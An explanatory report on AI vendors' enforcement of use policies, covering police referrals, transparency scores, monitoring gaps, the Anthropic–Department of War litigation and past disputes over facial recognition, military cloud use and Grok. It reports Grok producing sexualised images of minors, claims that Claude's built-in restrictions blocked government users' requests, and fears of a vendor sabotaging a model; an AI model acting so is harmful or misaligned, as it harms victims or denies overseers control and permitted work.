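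Companies also have serious reasons to limit police referrals. OpenAI has said that too many referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers turned up unannounced. As the base-rate example shows, a loose threshold would send police to many people who had only been angry or were writing fiction. Some people might also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including those it could have calmed or persuaded to get help. A rule that works in Canada could be dangerous in a country where the police treat a protest as a threat of violence.

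Referrals also bypass a protection that users otherwise have, because no judge checks the evidence before the company makes one. Under its data request policy, OpenAI (2026) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In late 2025, it applied the emergency test strictly, disclosing data in response to one of the ten emergency requests it received.

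Overriding someone's privacy is easier to justify when they threaten others than when they endanger only themselves, because the potential victim of a threat has not chosen the risk. OpenAI makes this distinction when deciding what to refer to the police. In a statement quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, it said it was not referring self-harm cases, citing the "uniquely private nature" of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

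On balance, the looser criteria look like an improvement. People who plan violence don't necessarily type out the target and the date, and a test that depends on such details will miss them. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI now refers too many people to the police. Its transparency page lists 794 government requests for data in the first half of 2026, but not how many people OpenAI reported to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI could publish that number, and how many of the reports the police considered justified, without revealing anything about any individual user.

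### How open are vendors about enforcement?

Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. A later project in which he took part, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreeing 89% of the time, and the companies could then contest the results. (Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.)

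The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Microsoft declined to take part. Because 55 of the indicators were new and only nine stayed the same, the drop does not prove that companies became more secretive, although some did withdraw information they had disclosed.

Five indicators on use policies cover who may use the model, what they may use it for, how the company enforces the rules, how often it does so, and whether the rules differ between regions.

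| Indicators met | Companies |
|---|---|
| 5 | Anthropic |
| 4 | AI21, Amazon, Google, IBM, Writer |
| 3 | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |
| 2 | Meta |

All 13 vendors met the indicators on permitted users and uses, which a company can satisfy by publishing its rules, and this raised their average openness score to 69%. On the other three indicators, they earned 19 of a possible 39 points, and Meta earned none.

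Even a perfect score would not mean that enforcement works, because a company can earn the point for publishing its number of bans while missing most violations. The 2025 edition also dropped the earlier indicators on whether companies justify their enforcement decisions and allow appeals, so a vendor could score well on these five without giving banned users an explanation.

### Where vendors can't see misuse

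All of this enforcement requires the vendor to see what people do with its model, and in several common arrangements it can't.

**Open-weight models.** If the user threatening Adler runs a downloaded model at home, the vendor has no account to close and its staff receive no flag. Even if the licence forbids threats, the vendor would have to learn of the breach from someone else.

**Resellers and deployers.** In an earlier report on abusive images, Anthropic said it matches uploads against known child abuse images on its own services, while its "third-party partners maintain their own screening and detection systems". How well a safeguard works may therefore depend on where a customer buys Claude. Deployers also make individual users harder to identify. If 40 recruiters use an assistant through their firm's single account, the vendor may be unable to tell which of them is tracking Adler. IBM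 and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, told Wan and colleagues that they lack information from deployers about how people use their models.

**Private and classified systems.** A government agency may run a model on a network that the vendor's ordinary staff aren't cleared to access. The vendor can still write limits into the contract and train the model to refuse some requests, but it will probably learn of a use the contract forbids only if the agency reports it. Strict terms are of limited use if nobody independent of the agency can check compliance.

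Some business customers get "zero data retention", meaning the vendor doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this, since stored records can leak or end up in court. Software can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but staff can't read the conversation later, notice a pattern that develops over several weeks, or check whether a ban was a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be for the vendor to keep only the conversations its software flags, or for the customer to keep the logs and let an auditor inspect them after a serious complaint.

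These gaps mean enforcement is strictest for ordinary people with consumer accounts. Government agencies and large companies, which can do more damage with the same model, can often negotiate less monitoring.

### Protecting researchers who test the rules

Independent researchers could measure some of what vendors miss. For example, they could open 100 test accounts, send threats against invented people, and count how many accounts stay open. This would provide better evidence of missed violations than published ban counts, but it would break the use policy. A researcher could lose access in the middle of a project, and others at her university might lose theirs if they share an account. If she asks permission first, the company can choose who tests it and will know when to expect the test.

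Wan and colleagues base some of their indicators on proposals for a safe harbour for good-faith research. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, one of their co-authors, and other researchers proposed that vendors promise not to take legal action over such research or suspend accounts for it. A vendor could rely on universities or other independent bodies to vouch for researchers instead of deciding itself who qualifies.

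Any hacker could claim to be a researcher. A vendor could reduce that risk by protecting only particular conduct, such as registering a plan with an independent body beforehand, using invented victims and reporting flaws before publishing them. The vendor could also keep all its safeguards on. The model could still refuse requests, and the software could still suspend the account, as long as the vendor restored it once the researcher showed the registered plan. An attacker would gain very little from this protection, and the suspension would be useful data.

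The Transparency Index records only whether companies disclose their policy on legal action against researchers. IBM discloses its policy, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI do not, since they met none of the seven indicators on monitoring after release. Even if a vendor promised not to sue, its systems could still ban researchers automatically, which is probably the more common problem. Vendors also cannot waive criminal law, so even a generous safe harbour would not let researchers test detection systems with real images of child abuse.

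## What happened when a government rejected a vendor's limits?

A government that dislikes a vendor's use policy can buy from someone else, as a business can, but it can also use its legal powers against the vendor. In early 2026 the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) told Anthropic to drop two limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government declared the company a risk to national security. Two courts have since reviewed that decision under different laws and reached opposite results.

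### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, which is mostly undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Department used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, and that July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

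Anthropic allowed the Department many more uses of Claude than it allows the public. By January 2026 the Department's version of the use policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting weapons attack people without human control.

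Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits. It couldn't see the Department's prompts, and it couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. Claude Gov came with software that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic had no access to the scores and the software couldn't block anything.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department wanted an "any lawful use" term, which would let it use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two.

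Suppose the Department buys the location records of millions of phones from data brokers and has a model work out each owner's weekly routine. Buying such records may be lawful even where demanding them from a phone company would require a warrant. If it is, an "any lawful use" term would allow the project, but Anthropic's surveillance limit would forbid it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

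On weapons, he argued instead that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be grave. He also offered several times to help the Department move to another vendor if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one.

### From a directive to a deadline

On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every Department contract for AI services. This turned a disagreement with one supplier into a rule for all of them. Because the rule is an internal order rather than a statute, it covers only the Department's own contracts, and a later secretary could withdraw it.

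Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department, its partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the Department would be treating Claude as a danger in one case and as essential to national security in the other.

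Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Department the access it wanted.

President Trump replied on social media at 3:47 p.m. the next day, about an hour before the deadline. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Department to phase it out. Hegseth then posted an order for the Department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and forbade every company that does business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity with Anthropic". As worded, this would have stopped a manufacturer that sells boots to the military from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

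### Two designations and a removal order

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page risk memorandum on 2 March. Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Department systems within 180 days. (The appeals court later dated this order to 6 March, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).)

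Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. One, passed in 2010, lets the Department exclude suppliers from its national security systems. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Each law has its own definition of a supply chain risk and its own route to court, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a diary of a hearing in the California case, calls the designation under the 2010 law unprecedented.

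The negotiations were still under way on 4 March. That morning, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat", Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company about the government's actions. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

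### The California judgment

Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims on 27 August. Her judgment covered both the designation under the 2010 law and the social media posts by Trump and Hegseth.

For its free speech claim, Anthropic had to show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech.

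Lin found the motive in the government's own documents. Michael's memorandum cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. But Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years, during which the Department praised Claude and gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance. The government's lawyers also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. Lin reasoned that, if so, accepting the Department's terms wouldn't have removed the supposed risk.

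**Due process.** The government gave Anthropic no chance to answer the accusation before acting on it. Lin thought this mattered because the accusation rested on a technical mistake. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, and the government didn't dispute it. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version of Claude before delivering it. But other vendors could also sabotage their models, and the Department tests each model before using it.

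The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Michael argued that Anthropic's terms met this definition because they gave the company an "operational veto". Lin held that the law concerns covert acts and that openly insisting on a contract term is not sabotage.

She also found procedural failures. The Department had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but its letters to Congress contained no such discussion. Its own regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

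As for Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic, the government conceded that no statute authorised it.

Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. She also left the Department free to stop using Claude by lawful means. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

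### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The 2018 Act lets a company challenge its exclusion directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days of the notice (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic first asked the court to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending.

The court refused on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in how the Department obtains AI during an active military conflict. The Department reviewed and reaffirmed the designation in June. Anthropic then filed a second petition, which the court joined to the first. Foretek (2026) describes the second petition as a protective step in *Anthropic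 Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*.

On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They held that the Department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk in its information systems, whether the Department or a contractor had put it there.

*Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority's reasons were largely practical. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Department had also disagreed about whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas military operation. On free speech, the majority found that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Department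 considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion.

A model that refuses a lawful order mid-operation is a real problem, even if its maker means no harm, but the California record weakens both examples. The refusals took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the military operation in a conversation with a software supplier, but Anthropic took no action to stop it, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection.

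Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the 2018 Act's definition of a supply chain risk. She presumably thought Anthropic fell outside it, since the majority's decision depended on Anthropic falling within it. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", while Katsas and Rao had stressed how unpredictable AI models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

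### Why both rulings can stand

The courts ruled on different government actions, so the Department can obey both.

| Government action | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | No statute cited in the order | Judge Lin granted relief against most of the agencies that Anthropic sued |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None, as the government concedes | Judge Lin held it unlawful |
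| Designation as a supply chain risk | The 2010 law | Judge Lin held it unlawful |
| Exclusion from the Department's supply chain | The 2018 Act | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

A defence contractor may use Claude to run its payroll but may not build Claude into a system for the Department. Civilian agencies may also use Claude.

The definitions differ too. The 2010 law requires a risk from "an adversary", whereas the 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. An American company that objects openly fits the 2018 wording more easily. But the Act also refers to sabotage and malicious functions, so Anthropic can argue that Congress had deliberate interference in mind.

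The two courts' findings about motive are harder to reconcile because Michael's memorandum was the basis for both designations. Lin read it as evidence of retaliation, while the D.C. Circuit accepted much of its reasoning. This weakens one possible explanation, that the Department excluded Claude from its systems over the contract term and that Trump and Hegseth added the wider measures to punish criticism. Neither court has to follow the other, so the disagreement could last until a higher court settles it.

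On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth did not provide the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with earlier rulings, including Lin's.

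The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but they make the September decision less secure than an ordinary appeals ruling.

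### What other vendors agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published parts of it. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. On 2 March it added stronger language on surveillance.

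| | Anthropic's refused limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of weapons where law or Department policy requires a human |
| Other decisions | No further limit at issue | No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human |
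| Who can check | The Department; Anthropic can't see its prompts | OpenAI, through monitoring software and security-cleared staff |
| Can the vendor stop a use? | Not once the model is deployed | Its software can intervene, and it may end the contract after a breach |

**Surveillance.** OpenAI's original clause banned only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and defined even that by reference to existing law. The March clause is much better because it prohibits the "deliberate tracking" of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. If Ruth Adler is American, the Department may not use OpenAI's model to follow her through purchased phone records. This may protect her more than Anthropic's limit would, because that limit covers only mass surveillance.

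The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave a gap, however. If an analyst uses the model to study a foreign shipping company and the model also assembles a detailed file on Adler, an American employee, the Department could argue that it never set out to track her. Amodei had warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, also cannot use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The Department confirmed this when the two sides amended the contract.

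OpenAI's weapons clause prohibits the company's model from directing a weapon only if the law or Department policy requires human control of that weapon. Anthropic's limit would have applied even without such a requirement.

OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so the Department can't loosen the limits by rewriting its policies. The published text supports this only in part. It gives a date for the Department's directive on autonomous weapons, but the ban refers to "law, regulation, or Department policy" without a date. A lawyer for the Department could argue that this means the policy in force when someone uses the weapon.

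OpenAI also relies on its models running only in the cloud, not on weapons. This rules out using them in a drone that must work without a connection, but not in one that receives instructions over a data link. OpenAI would have to rely on its software and staff to notice the second use.

OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update it while the Department is using the model. If the software blocked a lawful request, the Department could object that it had paid to use the model for "all lawful purposes", and the published clauses don't settle who would win that dispute.

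This arrangement complicates the government's case against Anthropic. Michael feared a vendor that could interfere during an operation. Anthropic had no access that would let it do so, but the Department agreed to terms that give OpenAI some such access on the same day that Hegseth ordered Anthropic's designation. If the Department answers that it trusted OpenAI not to abuse this access because OpenAI had accepted its principle of lawful use, then its objection is to Anthropic's position rather than to vendors' power over military systems.

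Google's April 2026 agreement is known mainly from press reports. The Next Web distinguished between supplying general-purpose models and building a specific weapon. That distinction limits what Google's engineers make, but it does not by itself bar the Department from using the models in any particular way, such as to rank possible targets. Without the full contract, outsiders can't tell who verifies the Department's compliance or whether Google could stop a use it objected to.

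### OpenAI's later principles

OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships came after this agreement and reflect what the company calls "an evolution in our approach". They are company policy, so they don't change the Department's contract by themselves.

They are more detailed on surveillance than the February red line. OpenAI won't support domestic use of AI for "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, for inferring people's sensitive traits and using them against those people, or for retaliating against anyone who exercises a legal right. It also rules out fabricating evidence. Because the monitoring restriction covers only "unauthorized or unconstrained" uses, OpenAI might accept a surveillance programme that a legislature has approved and limited, however many people it covers.

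The principles are looser on weapons than OpenAI's position in February, when it ruled out using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The principles forbid systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but they don't require a person to approve each attack. For example, an officer could authorise a system to destroy uncrewed boats in one stretch of water for six hours and let it choose which boats to hit. OpenAI would examine such a project closely but might support it.

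The principles also forbid helping a government evade legal limits or oversight. High-risk systems should let government oversight officials inspect how an agency uses them, with extra tools such as audit logs where the risk justifies it.

### Who should decide?

The government's main argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary or cut off money, but neither chose Amodei. The D.C. Circuit's majority put it in constitutional terms, writing that the president and the Secretary must "determine how best to balance the competing risks". A supplier also knows less than the government about a particular operation. And a military that accepts one company's moral conditions may soon have to accept many. An officer planning a rescue might then have to check whether the vendors' terms for the mapping software, the translation tool and the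 drones all allow it.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a more careful version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the government's position. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system and then keeping control over lawful military uses of it.

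As an example of what such control might involve, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Department to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its two limits. But if Michael's account is accurate, such an exception would have been of little use in an emergency, because the crew of a ship under attack from a swarm of drones could hardly wait for a company executive to answer the phone.

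Anthropic's defenders reply that declining to sell something isn't a veto. Hegseth himself said that the Department had many other vendors, and OpenAI signed within days. The Department kept all its legal powers, though it had to exercise some of them without Claude. A seller may also know better than its customer what its product can't do. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was partly a warning about reliability, like a manufacturer's refusal to certify a crane for loads it has never tested. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so the military world is not united behind Hegseth's view.

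The government's best answer is that it has less choice after it buys. Trump and Hegseth allowed six months to replace Claude, which suggests that the Department had built it deeply into its work. A vendor that objects during those months has considerable leverage. Few companies make the most capable models, and if all of them adopted the same two limits, they could block a policy that Congress had approved. But the Department can reduce this danger without punishing anyone if it reads the terms before it buys, uses more than one vendor, and requires each to help with an orderly handover, as Anthropic had offered to do.

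The other dispute is about the law itself. Anthropic thinks surveillance law hasn't caught up with software that can turn millions of scattered records into a profile of each person. The government can answer that Congress should fix this, and that a company that dislikes the law has no more right than anyone else to write its own. That is a fair point about permanent rules. OpenAI largely agrees. It argues in its principles that democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, not "a small group of private actors", though it also lists uses it won't support.

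But Congress can take years to act, and someone has to decide what happens in the meantime. In practice, "lawful" often means what the government's own lawyers consider lawful, and for a classified programme a court may never review their judgment. Some of the limits on autonomous weapons come from the Department's own policy, which it can rewrite. An "any lawful use" term therefore lets the customer set some of its own limits. A vendor's refusal doesn't solve that problem, since the Department can carry out the same project with another company's model. Refusal does force the Department to look for another vendor, and in this case it made the disagreement public, so Congress could take it up.

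The argument for democratic control therefore justifies ending a contract with a vendor whose terms the government won't accept. Anthropic never disputed that the Department could do this. The argument gives much less support to Hegseth's order that a boot manufacturer stop using Claude, and the government's lawyers did not try to defend that order on its merits.

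## What makes a company change its position on a controversial use?

Anthropic kept its two limits even after the US government punished it for them. Other companies have changed their position on a controversial use under less pressure, and some later changed back. Five well-known disputes since 2018 concern police, soldiers, spies and sexual images, and a published rule alone rarely settled them.

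### Facial recognition for police

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition software, which can compare a face with a database of photographs. The software matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mug shots, according to Fortune (2020). The results suggested that it was particularly weak at identifying people of colour. Amazon disputed the results.

Civil liberties groups and some of Amazon's investors also feared that police would use the software for mass surveillance. Orlando's police department, one of two in an Amazon pilot, let its contract lapse that June, as Detrick reported in *The Orlando Police Department Is Ending Its Test of Amazon Facial Recognition* (2018). Amazon's employees asked the company to scale back the project, but Amazon defended it for another two years, according to The Verge's *Amazon extends ban on police use of its facial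 recognition software*.

In May 2020 a white police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and racism in American policing became a national issue. On 8 June IBM told Congress that it would stop selling facial recognition. Two days later Amazon barred police from using its facial recognition software, Rekognition, for a year, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". It continued to let organisations that fight human trafficking and child kidnapping use the software. Microsoft also stopped selling the technology to police that month. IBM's decision was the broadest, according to TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, because it also halted development and research.

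Congress did not pass the rules. In May 2021 Amazon extended its ban without giving an end date or a reason, the Associated Press reported. States and cities had passed their own restrictions by then, but a federal law did not appear close, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*.

Amazon's ban is narrower than it sounded. The company has said that the FBI's use of Rekognition does not violate it, according to Globus Studio's *Amazon stands firm on sale of facial-recognition technology to FBI despite moratorium*. Microsoft's ban, which is written into its code of conduct, also covers only state and local police. IBM's current position is less clear because it announced its withdrawal in a letter to Congress, which gives outsiders no contract term to check.

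### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage to help find targets. Thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. Management resisted at first, then decided not to renew the contract. Google then published AI principles, pledging not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, adds that the episode made Google wary of defence work generally.

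Google kept the pledge for more than six years before removing it in February 2025. Hegseth demanded "any lawful use" terms from every AI supplier eleven months later, so his demand can't have caused the removal.

In April 2026, when news leaked that Google was about to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. They argued that Google would be unable to see what the military did with the models, and that a wrong decision could cause "irreparable damage" to its reputation, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). Google signed anyway. A spokesperson said the company still agreed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The letter later reached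 about a thousand signatures, but Google did not change its decision.

The current and former employees who spoke to Nolan gave several reasons for the difference from 2018. Layoffs had made people more afraid for their jobs, and managers hoped that AI might replace some engineers. Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after Maven, which made organising harder. It also never clearly told staff that it was negotiating the contract, and some didn't know the letter existed.

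Google's market position had also changed. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and the chipmaker Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, so a refusal would probably have sent the work to a competitor. Anthropic had refused, and the Pentagon was trying to exclude it from military supply chains. Google's managers could therefore describe a refusal as a legal and commercial risk, an argument nobody could make in 2018.

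The missing pledge probably mattered less, since Google had not yet made one at the time of the Maven protest. A written promise would have made the 2026 letter harder to answer, but Google had already shown that it could delete such a promise.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft did not change its terms in its dispute over the Israeli military. In May 2025, after employees and others raised concerns about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) reported on an internal review and an outside firm's fact-finding. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had used Microsoft's products to harm people or had broken its terms. The company conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers or on the government cloud that other companies supplied.

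On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls that it had obtained through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft said that its terms prohibited such use and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith explained that investigators had searched the company's own records, such as accounts, emails and internal documents. They had not opened the customer's files, since Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The company's records supported parts of the article, including the unit's use of storage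 in the Netherlands.

Smith thanked The Guardian, which had sources outside Microsoft with information the company could not get. That reasonably explains why the press found the recordings first. It doesn't fully explain the result in May, because the evidence Microsoft cited in September came from its own business records. The earlier reviewers were presumably asking broader questions and didn't know to look for a particular unit's storage in a particular country.

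The withdrawal enforced Microsoft's rule but probably did little for the people whose calls Israel had recorded. The unit had stored up to 8,000 terabytes of data in the Dutch data centre, according to Ynet's *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the country within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to Guardian extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

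Microsoft has since promised, in its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, to make closer checks before it signs national security contracts and to repeat them when a war or a change in a project alters the risk. It also promised to review how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. This suggests a worry that staff with foreign clearances might know things about a customer that they can't tell Microsoft, although the company doesn't put it that way.

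The head of Microsoft's Israeli business left in May 2026. The digital rights group EFF welcomed the departure as a sign that someone could lose their job for breaking the company's human rights commitments, but complained that the public had to infer the connection between the two. EFF also noted that Microsoft had not said exactly which services it had suspended.

Microsoft still sells the ministry cloud services, software and AI tools, including translation. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, reported that the ministry would probably seek to renew its main contracts on a smaller scale, and that some Israeli defence work had moved to Amazon and Google. In August 2026, a year after protesters camped at Microsoft's headquarters, organisers were still demanding that the company cut ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still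 needs to cut ties* (2026).

### Grok's images of real people

In late 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it produced the sexualised images of minors mentioned earlier, which the written policy already banned. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok produced, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images.

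The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. Minimal attire can mean an ordinary swimsuit, and some of the people may have consented to the images, so the figure is a better measure of how people used Grok than of abuse.

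X first responded publicly by putting the responsibility on users. In a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), the company said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. But punishment comes after the image has been made, and X controlled the software that made it. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three members for most of 2025, while Grok had, by one estimate, 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

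Governments acted quickly at first. Malaysia had restricted Grok nationwide by 12 January (Daily Sabah, *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images*, 2026). That same day, Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation into X, which can lead to a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Musk called Britain's threats to ban the service "any excuse for censorship". But on 14 January the prime minister told Parliament that X was moving to comply with British law, and X announced a technical block on editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

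According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, the block covers every user but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". The company's current policy forbids undressing real people in images anywhere. The policy therefore covers a woman in a country with no law against such images, but the software might not block them there.

The official investigations have moved much more slowly. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports that Ofcom welcomed the block but kept its case open, and that Britain's data protection regulator opened another. Ofcom (2026) was still publishing updates on its investigation in October. The European Commission had not decided its case by 3 December.

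Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a service's business in Britain or block access to the service there, but only while the service is still breaking its duties. A company that fixes the problem after the harm is done escapes that sanction, although it may still have to pay a fine. In *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter to a House of Lords committee, Ofcom asks for easier access to these orders and suggests a new power to require urgent action before it finishes an investigation.

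Vergnolle argues that better enforcement of existing law might have prevented the affair. The EU's Digital Services Act requires X to assess the risks of its service, but none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. In one report, X rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026, but Vergnolle doubts that another prohibition will help much if regulators don't enforce the old ones. The ban does address the tool itself, though, so a regulator doesn't first have to prove that a chatbot belongs in a social network's risk report.

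### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. The company's current use policy doesn't rule out erotica about consenting adults, but ChatGPT has no mode for it.

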